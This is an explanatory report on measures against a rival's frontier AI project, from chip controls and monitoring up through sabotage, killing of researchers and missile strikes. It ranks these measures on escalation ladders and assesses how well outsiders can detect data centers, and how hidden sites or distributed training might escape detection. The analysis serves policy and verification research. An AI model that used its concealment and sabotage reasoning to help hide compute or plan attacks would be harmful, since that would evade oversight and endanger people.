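# Graduated options for stopping rival AI development, from monitoring to sabotage and strikes

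## What a frontier AI project needs and what it means to stop it

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or a state to build artificial intelligence at or beyond the current limit of ability. A government that fears such a project in a rival country can monitor it, build limits into the chips it depends on, refuse to sell or rent out those chips, sabotage the computation that produces the model, or attack the data centers where that computation runs. The United States already restricts chip sales to China. The harsher measures appear mainly in strategy papers, and much of the debate about them goes back to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Whether such measures could stop a project depends on what the project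 needs and what counts as stopping it.

### Inputs and outputs

Developers make a model in a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialized chips adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers fit the data. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Analysts often reduce the ingredients to three, as *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) does: compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI), data and algorithms. A government deciding where to apply pressure needs a longer list, because compute consists of chips, buildings and electricity, all of which depend on people and money. In the table below, the outsider is the rival government, and the last column shows whether the project could replace what it lost.

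| | Can an outsider see it? | Withhold it? | Destroy it? | Can the project replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Partly, through sales and customs records | Yes, while few firms make them | Yes | Slowly, if foreign suppliers refuse |
| Data centers | Yes, from satellites | Only rented ones abroad | Yes | Slowly, or by renting elsewhere |
| Electricity | Mostly | Rarely, since supply is local | Yes | Partly, with other plants or generators |
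| Data | Barely | Only what comes from the outsider | Hardly, since copies are cheap | Mostly |
| Algorithms | Only if published or leaked | Only its own secrets | No | Yes, by reinvention |
| Skilled people | Partly, through papers and hiring | Partly, through visas and better offers | Only by violence | Over years |
| Money | Partly | Foreign investment only | No | Yes, if a state pays |
| Model weights | Only if released or stolen | No, the project makes them | Only by reaching every copy | Yes, from a backup or a new run |
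| Published methods | Yes | No | No | No need |

Chips are the input outsiders can most easily withhold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American designer Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute above 60%, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium for this reason. China's main substitute comes from Huawei. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, the American research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

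Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought finished chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for AI hardware.) The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which suggests how poorly outsiders can count chips once they have left the factory.

A large data center is much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip supply figures to assess Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Analysts can't tell from any of this what the machines are computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China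 uses its compute without something like a know-your-customer rule.

A missile can wreck a data center, but the project may not depend on that one site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI also reports that much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top labs. A developer that loses one site can try to rent another, displacing its current users. Supply is also growing quickly, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Rented capacity and growing supply would help a Chinese developer less, since it draws on a far smaller pool of compute and its foreign suppliers may refuse to add to it.

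Money matters chiefly because it buys compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. An outside government can bar its own investors from investing in a rival's companies, but it cannot stop the rival's government from replacing that money.

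Data and algorithms are hard to restrict from outside because they can be copied at almost no cost and engineers who change employers take much of the know-how with them. One exception is the data used in distillation, where a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's more capable model. Chinese developers have used American models in this way. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that the practice could undercut the chip controls because it lets developers build on their competitors' abilities. American companies now try to block it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

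Observers disagree about how much Chinese progress owes to distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the primary driver of progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) are more worried and think distillation's influence is plausibly significant. They separate China's homegrown capability, which rests on domestic compute, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. This distinction is useful whatever the proportions, because a rival can withhold only what China gets from abroad.

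The outputs are harder still to take away. Model weights are a file, and a single strike can't remove copies kept in several places. Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so anyone can download them and no government can recall them. A state that wants to stop a project therefore has to act on the inputs, preferably before the training run ends. Chips still matter somewhat after training, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it.

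All this holds only while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that this requirement could change, which could affect rivals' ability to see and sabotage each other's projects.

### Two reasons to stop a rival

Strategists worry first that the rival will succeed. A state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that others can no longer resist it militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of dominance. In the milder one, AI yields new weapons, such as a cyberweapon that can suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence still holds. In the more severe one,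 which they call a "strategic monopoly", AI defeats nuclear deterrence too, for instance by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defense work. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and expect some leaders to reason about AI in the same way.

The other fear is that the rival will build an AI it cannot control. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they think it would likely end in human extinction. The danger grows if a project reaches intelligence recursion, where AI systems design their successors through fully autonomous research, because people would then find it harder to follow what the systems are doing. An accident of this kind would also affect other countries.

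Both fears rest on forecasts. Negele and colleagues conclude that AI able to match humans at most economically useful cognitive work could fundamentally alter the distribution of economic and military power, but they also report that experts disagree on how soon it will come and how much it would change. A government can act on either fear without being certain, but it needs to know which one it is acting on. If it fears domination, it can sensibly slow its rival while continuing its own project. If it fears loss of control, the same policy leaves the danger from its own project in place, and the delay helps only if someone uses it to make AI controllable.

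### Halt, delay and deter

Halting a project means keeping it from its goal for as long as the measures against it last. If a country admits inspectors to its large data centers and no training run above an agreed size takes place while they remain, that counts as a halt even if training resumes the day they leave. Barnett and Scher use the word more broadly, for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last for decades.

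Delaying a project means postponing its goal. For example, on November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licenses before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), planned for November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

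Deterring a rival means making it choose not to try. A government that shelves its plan for a superintelligence project because it expects others to wreck the project has been deterred, even though no one has attacked it.

The same measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Z.AI's flagship model is late, partly because of the new safeguards against distillation, yet in the same week the company released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. Its competitor Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, The Business Times also reported. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models and that the gap could reach nine months if they lost distillation entirely, according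 to The News International. These are insiders' forecasts, some from anonymous sources, and they may prove wrong, but all of them describe delays and none describes a company giving up.

Covert sabotage, which is meant to go unnoticed or look like an accident, can delay a project for as long as the victim blames its own engineers. It cannot deter the victim, who doesn't know about the threat. An open attack makes the threat clear, but it may also convince the victim that it needs the technology more than ever. The attacker would then gain a year of delay and lose any chance that the victim will agree to stop.

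The value of a delay also depends on what the other side does in the meantime. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that if American companies slowed down for safety, the value of doing so would depend on how fast China closed the gap during the slowdown, which today's gap does not predict well.

### Determined projects and private owners

How long a delay lasts depends on how determined the project is, meaning whether it has a state behind it, backers who will absorb heavy losses, and time to prepare. The state can pay for new chips and take computing power from other users. Willingness to bear losses matters because even a large data center costs little compared with what countries spend in a national emergency. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of US GDP, while Horinger's $6.4 billion is a tiny fraction of China's GDP. With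 time, a government can stockpile chips, spread them over many sites and build up its own suppliers.

China has at least the first of these. US intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that it "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030 (quoted in Just Security, a law and policy journal). It also has many developers, so stopping one would not stop the country. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

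Companies run most frontier projects, and a company may give up where a state would persist, because its investors can withdraw. But a company is still not a safe target. An attack on a data center in Tennessee would be an attack on the United States, even if a company owned it, and Beijing may well see a measure against Z.AI or DeepSeek as a measure against China. The victim's government might also take over the project, and a company that had been watching its costs would then have government money to draw on. Third countries are affected too. The News International reported that Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia processors in an Indonesian data center.

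### The contest in late 2026

The United States leads in frontier AI. Epoch AI's figures, which run to early 2026, show that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Later tests are consistent with this. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model performed significantly worse than the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks.

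*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. This need not conflict with estimates of the gap in months, because models that are months apart can have similar scores near the top of a test. It is less certain whether the gap is narrowing. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the real gap may be widening, since American companies use their own AI to speed up work on the next generation.

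The gap in compute is far greater. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

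This imbalance affects which measures each government can use. Washington can slow a Chinese project by refusing to sell it AI chips. Beijing has no comparable supply to withhold, so it would probably have to turn sooner to other kinds of pressure against an American project, including sabotage.

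## Ranking the measures: escalation ladders and their thresholds

An escalation ladder ranks hostile measures by severity. Governments can use one to plan a conflict, signal during it and keep it limited. The idea and most of the arguments over whether it works come from American nuclear strategy of the early 1960s.

### Kahn's rungs and Schelling's limits

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew up the best-known ladder in his book *On Escalation* (1965). The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted forty-four rungs and six thresholds in its review. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top is a "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. A threshold is a point that both sides recognize as a change in kind. Kahn's thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The first three run from diplomatic gestures,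 through shows of force and harassment, to crises in which people come to believe that nuclear war could happen. The next four are limited nuclear use, attacks on the enemy's homeland, all-out war against its armed forces and war against its cities. Baloogan Campaign's wiki page *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces much of the text on each group.

Kahn didn't expect every crisis to escalate this far. In a Hudson Institute collection of quotations, he calls the ladder a "methodological device" and describes many paths between a minor crisis and all-out war, none of them inevitable. Kahn co-founded the institute, a think tank. In 1960 he had been more pessimistic about controlling escalation. Prospect links his change of view to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step.

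He was less hopeful about restoring a threshold after someone had crossed it. He thought two or three uses of nuclear weapons would leave only a weak barrier against the next. Similarly, if one government halted a training run with missile strikes on data centers and got away with it, others might find the option easier to consider.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why some limits hold and others don't. Enemies who can't negotiate freely need a limit that both can recognize without discussing it, so it must differ in kind from the alternatives. For example, neither side used poison gas as a weapon of war in Europe in World War II. A ban on all gas was easy to understand, while a rule allowing some gas would have had to settle how much, where and against whom. In Korea the line between atomic weapons and all others held,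 but Schelling doubted that a limit on the size of atomic weapons could have held. By the same reasoning, two AI rivals could probably recognize a rule against physical attacks. They would struggle with a rule that allowed sabotage that delayed training by a week but not by a month, especially if the victim could not tell how much time it had lost.

Schelling also warned that limits are harder to convey when the victim retaliates in a different place or by a different method, because its enemy can't see where the retaliation will stop. China would face this problem in responding to a chip embargo, because it can't retaliate in kind. Kahn put such responses on a separate rung, "large compound escalation," in which a country retaliates in a second theater while the original crisis is still intense. Each act may look fairly mild even as the overall conflict becomes much more dangerous.

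Another of Schelling's ideas explains how a modest step can frighten a powerful opponent. A government can't credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it too, but it can credibly do something that *might* lead to war, because panic, accident or a misread intention could put events beyond anyone's control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He compared it to rocking a rowboat to frighten the other person in it, which is more believable than threatening to drown them both. Each step up the ladder therefore puts pressure on the rival in two ways, through the damage it does and through the added risk of general war, which the attacker also runs.

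That risk accumulates. Schelling imagined exposing both sides to a 1% chance of disaster for every week that the opponent refuses to comply. If the weekly chance is *p*, the chance of disaster within *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a week, this comes to about 23% after half a year and 41% after a year. This is why Schelling wanted the opponent to be able to comply quickly. A sabotage campaign that only delays a project, and has to continue for as long as the rival keeps trying, fits this condition badly.

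He also distinguished deterrent threats, which keep an opponent from starting something, from "compellent" threats, which make it act or stop. Compelling is harder because the threatener usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives in. A warning never to begin an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research) is meant to deter, while repeated attacks on a training run under way are meant to compel.

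### The ladders for AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has five steps: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical force) and broader hostilities. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as a progression from smaller, covert and focused attacks to larger ones, which ultimately threaten assets unrelated to AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney ranks six actions China might take against an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), though he thinks the logic applies to any pair of rivals. The table combines the two lists and adds the peaceful measures. A dash means the ladder has no such step.

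| Measure | Hendrycks and colleagues | Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Rung 1, as espionage | – |
| Limits built into chips | – | – |
| Refusal to sell chips or rent out computing | – | In an endnote, outside the ranking |
| Covert cyber sabotage | Rung 2 | Rung 1 |
| Overt cyberattack | Rung 3 | Rung 1 |
| Deniable physical sabotage | No clear place | Rung 2 |
| Killing of leading researchers | – | Rung 3 |
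| Conventional missile strike | Rung 4 | Rung 4 |
| Nuclear strike on AI sites | – | Rung 5 |
| Attack reaching well beyond AI | Rung 5, as broader hostilities | Rung 6, as a nuclear detonation at high altitude |

The lists differ most in the middle. Hendrycks and colleagues separate hidden cyberattacks from open ones, while Delaney puts all cyberattacks on one rung and distinguishes more finely among acts of violence. His last rung is an electromagnetic pulse, which would wreck electronics across much of the continental United States. He considers the measures toward the end of his list much less likely.

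Neither ladder includes peaceful ways of restricting a rival's computing power. Delaney groups export controls with sanctions and proxy wars, as pressure "not directly related to AI". That is an odd description of chip controls, which restrict the input that a frontier project can least easily replace. Leaving them out also makes a cyberattack look like the mildest way to slow a rival, although Washington is already using export controls to do that. Limits built into chips belong slightly below export controls, because the rival still gets the hardware, though on the seller's conditions.

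Barnett and Scher are more tentative. They mention corrupting a training run and destroying data centers, but they leave what the escalation ladder would look like, and whether sabotage would work repeatedly, as questions for research. They call destroying data centers a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations and note that most historical sabotage took place in wartime.

### Four scales on one ladder

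A single ranking combines at least four scales. The first is force, which ranges from none to nuclear weapons. The second is visibility, which covers both whether the victim knows that someone harmed it deliberately and whether it knows who did. The third is harm to bystanders, which depends on how many people outside the AI project suffer and how badly. The fourth is reversibility, or how fully the parties can undo the effects. The scales often move together. Espionage, for example, is covert and damages nothing, while war is highly visible, destructive and irreversible for those it kills. Measures between these extremes can be severe on one scale and mild on another.

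| Case | Force used | Visibility | Harm to bystanders | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip embargo | None | Open | Wide but mostly economic | High, apart from lost time |
| Cyberattack that disables a power plant | None directly | Obvious outage, perhaps a hidden author | Potentially severe | High if the equipment survives |
| Deniable arson at a data center | Physical | Obvious fire, hidden author | Depends on the site | Slow, through rebuilding |
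| Killing of researchers | Lethal | Obvious if violent, perhaps a hidden author | Low beyond the victims and their families | None |
| Missile strike on a remote data center | Military | Open | Possibly low | Slow, through rebuilding |

A cyberattack on a power plant sits low on both published ladders because no one fires a weapon. But the plant may supply hospitals and homes as well as a data center, so the attack could kill people, and the victim may judge it by those deaths. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. A cyberattack could therefore provoke a stronger response than a missile strike on a remote, almost empty building.

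Covert sabotage belongs low on the ladder only while its sponsor stays secret. Delaney's second rung covers sabotage by hired American criminals, who might sever a data center's cables, disrupt its power supply or bomb it. Kahn placed a similar rung, violent harassment through clandestine or unattributed channels, just above harassment that stays within the law. But if investigators trace the payments for an arson attack to a foreign government, the victim's leaders face an attack on their own soil and a public that expects a response. The attack then moves several rungs up the ladder, although the attacker has done nothing more. Covert sabotage is therefore a threat that leaves something to chance, even if the attacker didn't intend to make one.

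A total chip embargo could be more escalatory than it seems. Kahn ranked a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade twentieth of his forty-four rungs, above a large conventional war and just below the first limited nuclear war, because an embargo continues over time. His ranking doesn't carry over directly, since he had a country's trade in mind and chips are a small part of that. China has also lived with partial chip controls for years without going to war over them. But if Beijing decides that AI will settle the military balance, it might see an embargo joined by every chipmaker as an attempt to make China permanently weaker, which would make Kahn's comparison closer.

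According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, actors are particularly likely to keep escalating when they face an existential threat or are at a disadvantage at the current level of conflict. Under a total embargo, China might believe it faces such a threat, and it would certainly be at a disadvantage, since it can't win a contest of withholding chips. But an embargo is useful in a negotiation because Washington could lift it in a day, whereas the killing of a researcher can't be reversed.

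Delaney ranks those killings below a missile strike. This is reasonable if the scale measures military force, but less so if it measures deaths, because a strike on a remote site at night might kill no one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI data centers far from population centers, and Delaney lists remote siting among the policies for those who prefer MAIM to an American race. Distance would reduce the harm to bystanders, but a missile strike would still involve the same military force.

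Location also matters because an attack on an enemy's homeland crosses what Kahn considered an especially important threshold. If a Chinese developer rents chips in a Southeast Asian data center, an attack there might alarm Beijing less than an attack in Inner Mongolia. But it would also be an attack on the host country, and a ladder designed for two rivals doesn't account for third countries.

If Schelling was right that only differences in kind make durable limits, force is the most likely of the four scales to provide them. "No physical attack" and "no nuclear weapons" are simple rules. "No deaths" is also simple, but an attacker who shuts down a power plant can't be sure that nobody will die. Reversibility is mostly a matter of degree, and visibility depends partly on how good the victim's investigators are. However, a ladder based on force ranks the power plant shutdown wrongly. Rivals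 would need an additional rule about targets, such as leaving the public electricity supply alone, and that would be hard to follow where a data center draws its power from the public grid.

### Why climb gradually

Supporters of gradual escalation say it shows resolve, gives the rival a chance to back down, and may make harsher measures unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply escalating measures that show growing alarm at a rival's project and readiness to go further. They argue that even where talks have failed, an early, limited attack can signal to the rival that it has crossed a line.

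Delaney argues that AI development has few obvious red lines, or limits whose crossing would trigger a response. A project can grow through many small increases in computing power, none of which seems worth a crisis, so a government may have to act to show where its limit lies. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time for negotiation. He adds that acting in stages could make Chinese threats more believable, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

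Hendrycks and Khoja see value in the ladder even when the rival refuses to stop. The rival has to spend money and effort protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it keeps going despite demands for transparency and several milder attacks, other states also learn something about its intentions and can better justify a harsher step.

The historical record for this kind of signaling is poor. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) recounts a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis. It proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should be meant to send a message about risk, with the destruction of targets incidental. Gavin objects that Soviet leaders could have mistaken the message for the start of a general war. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later called such an exchange "a mug's game" in which the Americans might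 use three weapons, the Soviets six, and the Americans 12, until someone decided to gain the advantage of striking first.

The Johnson administration drew on Schelling's ideas when it bombed North Vietnam in graduated steps, using conventional weapons, to make the North end its support for the insurgency in the South. The bombing failed to do so, and Gavin counts it among the worst and most tragic military operations in American history.

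Vietnam is a serious warning about sending messages with bombs. The bombing was supposed to work mainly by changing minds in Hanoi, whereas sabotage that ruins an AI training run delays the project even if its leaders completely misunderstand the message. However, a misunderstood attack may also bring retaliation that the attacker did not expect.

### Hidden acts, different rankings and late starts

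Covert measures are poor signals of resolve. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it later backs down or breaks its word. A government that secretly corrupts a training run has not put its reputation at risk, and its victim may not notice any message. The lower rungs of both published AI ladders are therefore the least suited to showing resolve.

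Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who is responsible. This is plausible for general discouragement, but a victim that wants to negotiate has to know whom to approach and what they want. The attacker could deliver its message without stirring up the public by privately admitting its part to the other government. But it would then lose deniability where it matters most, and the victim could publish the admission.

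A second difficulty is that rivals may rank the rungs differently. Tow (2026), in *What Kahn Got Wrong*, argues that Kahn's ladder assumes opponents similar enough to read each other's signals the same way. Kahn himself thought that breaking off diplomatic relations could bring two countries close to war or merely look foolish, depending on the context. Rivals in AI have less shared experience to go on. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect a race for superintelligence to produce confrontations in which the rules are far less clear than they were in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Delaney also notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

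Discussion beforehand could reduce these differences. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate their escalation ladders clearly, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that continuing talks could clarify limits that start out vague. Some vagueness is tolerable. Delaney observes that Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but the possibility of a shootdown still restrains it.

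Schelling offers some support for trying this even with an unwilling partner. A proposed limit can guide both sides if both have heard it, because it may be the only proposal available in an emergency. But he saw why a government might refuse to discuss limits. If China made clear which attacks it would tolerate, those attacks would become safer for the United States to carry out. A state that fears sabotage may prefer its rival to worry that any attack could lead to war.

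Even an agreed ranking would not give leaders full control over escalation. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticizes the Cold War literature for relying heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once nuclear weapons were in use. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* observes that chance and the opponent's decisions can make escalation unexpectedly easy or hard. In 2022 some Americans proposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine as a limited humanitarian measure. NATO leaders rejected it partly because it would have exposed their forces to enemy fire, and no one could be confident of controlling what followed.

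The last objection is that a ladder is useful only to a government that starts early enough to use the lower rungs. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections allow months to years before it yields superintelligence. Months may still be short. If a recursion took three months and foreign intelligence services needed two to detect it, their government would have four weeks to choose a mild measure, see whether it worked, wait for a reply and prepare the next measure. Leaders who expected that timetable would be tempted to skip rungs or to act before they were sure.

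Better defenses could also remove rungs from the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government that wanted to stop its rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear escalation, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney goes further and suggests that, if one favors MAIM, developers should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Barnett and Scher describe a narrow target for security, which has to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it.

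A pause between rungs also helps a rival that does not intend to back down. It can use the time to copy its model weights, spread its chips over more sites and improve its defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja count such preparations as a burden on the rival and as evidence of its intentions. Both points are fair, but the milder measures may have stopped working by the time the evidence appears.

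## Monitoring: what outsiders can see of an AI project

A government can act against a rival's AI project only if it knows that the project exists and roughly how far along it is. It has to detect that there is a large computing site, that the site is training a new model, and that the model has a dangerous ability. Satellites can photograph the site. Training is harder to detect because it happens inside the building, where the same chips could be answering customers' questions instead. A dangerous ability is the hardest to detect because the model is a file, and even its developers may discover the ability only by testing.

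| Source of knowledge | A large site | Training | A dangerous ability | Does it need the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, above about 10 megawatts | No | No | No |
| Permits and company statements | Often | If announced | If announced | No, but the rival can stop publishing |
| Electricity records | Yes, even small sites | With a fast meter at the site | No | Usually |
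| Chip sales and shipments | Only how many chips are missing | No | No | Partly |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Declared inventories | Declared sites only | Only with further checks | No | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Yes, where inspectors may go | Yes | Only if inspectors can test the model | Yes |

### Finding the building

Analysts can find a large data center without its owner's help. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they start from news reports, permits and earlier research, then search satellite images for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these three features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The number and size of the cooling units indicate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers draw. Analysts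 estimate the amount of compute from that power and from the chips the owner probably has. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is running yet.

Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building in Google's Omaha data center and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But they once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

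On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by an intelligence company and a think tank, includes a map of Chinese sites. Intelligence agencies presumably see more than either source shows. Observers also get some warning because the largest data centers take nearly two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

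Satellites become much less useful for finding data centers below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. A program that classifies satellite images caught every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below, but four is too few to establish the exact cutoff.

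Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considered groups of just 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from MIRI researchers. With cooling, such a group draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. If it had its own meter, it would stand out even among businesses, most of which use far less power at night. Utilities have found hidden loads before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, traced the difference and cut the theft by over 80%.

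The method depends on honest reporting of grid data. The US government could use it to find a project hidden by an American company, but not one hidden by the Chinese government, which could falsify or withhold the records.

Chip records indicate how much compute could be missing, but not where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but around a million of the rest. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips smuggled into China, less than half the total that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates.

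### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. With active concealment, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range exceeds Huawei's whole site at Horinger. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that very little research exists on concealment and that intelligence agencies may do better than public analysts.

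On Parshall's assumptions about chip speed and efficiency, a hidden site of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about five months. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban training runs above that size. Two others set limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ operations, which a much smaller site could exceed.

Such a site would be difficult to power and house. It would need about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on this scale, so a state might be able to generate it off the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges an underwater site of 100,000 H100-equivalents feasible only under demanding conditions, since observers could see the construction at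 sea and perhaps the maintenance. Maintenance would be easier in a mine, and easier still in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff would not seem unusual.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. In conventional training, all the chips exchange results after every step, so developers want them in one building. In distributed training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares updates with the others. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American commercial and industrial sites use enough electricity to conceal a group of 16 chips behind their meters. Grid data can't reveal these groups, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random. The table shows how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years.

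| Size of training run | Groups of 16 chips needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

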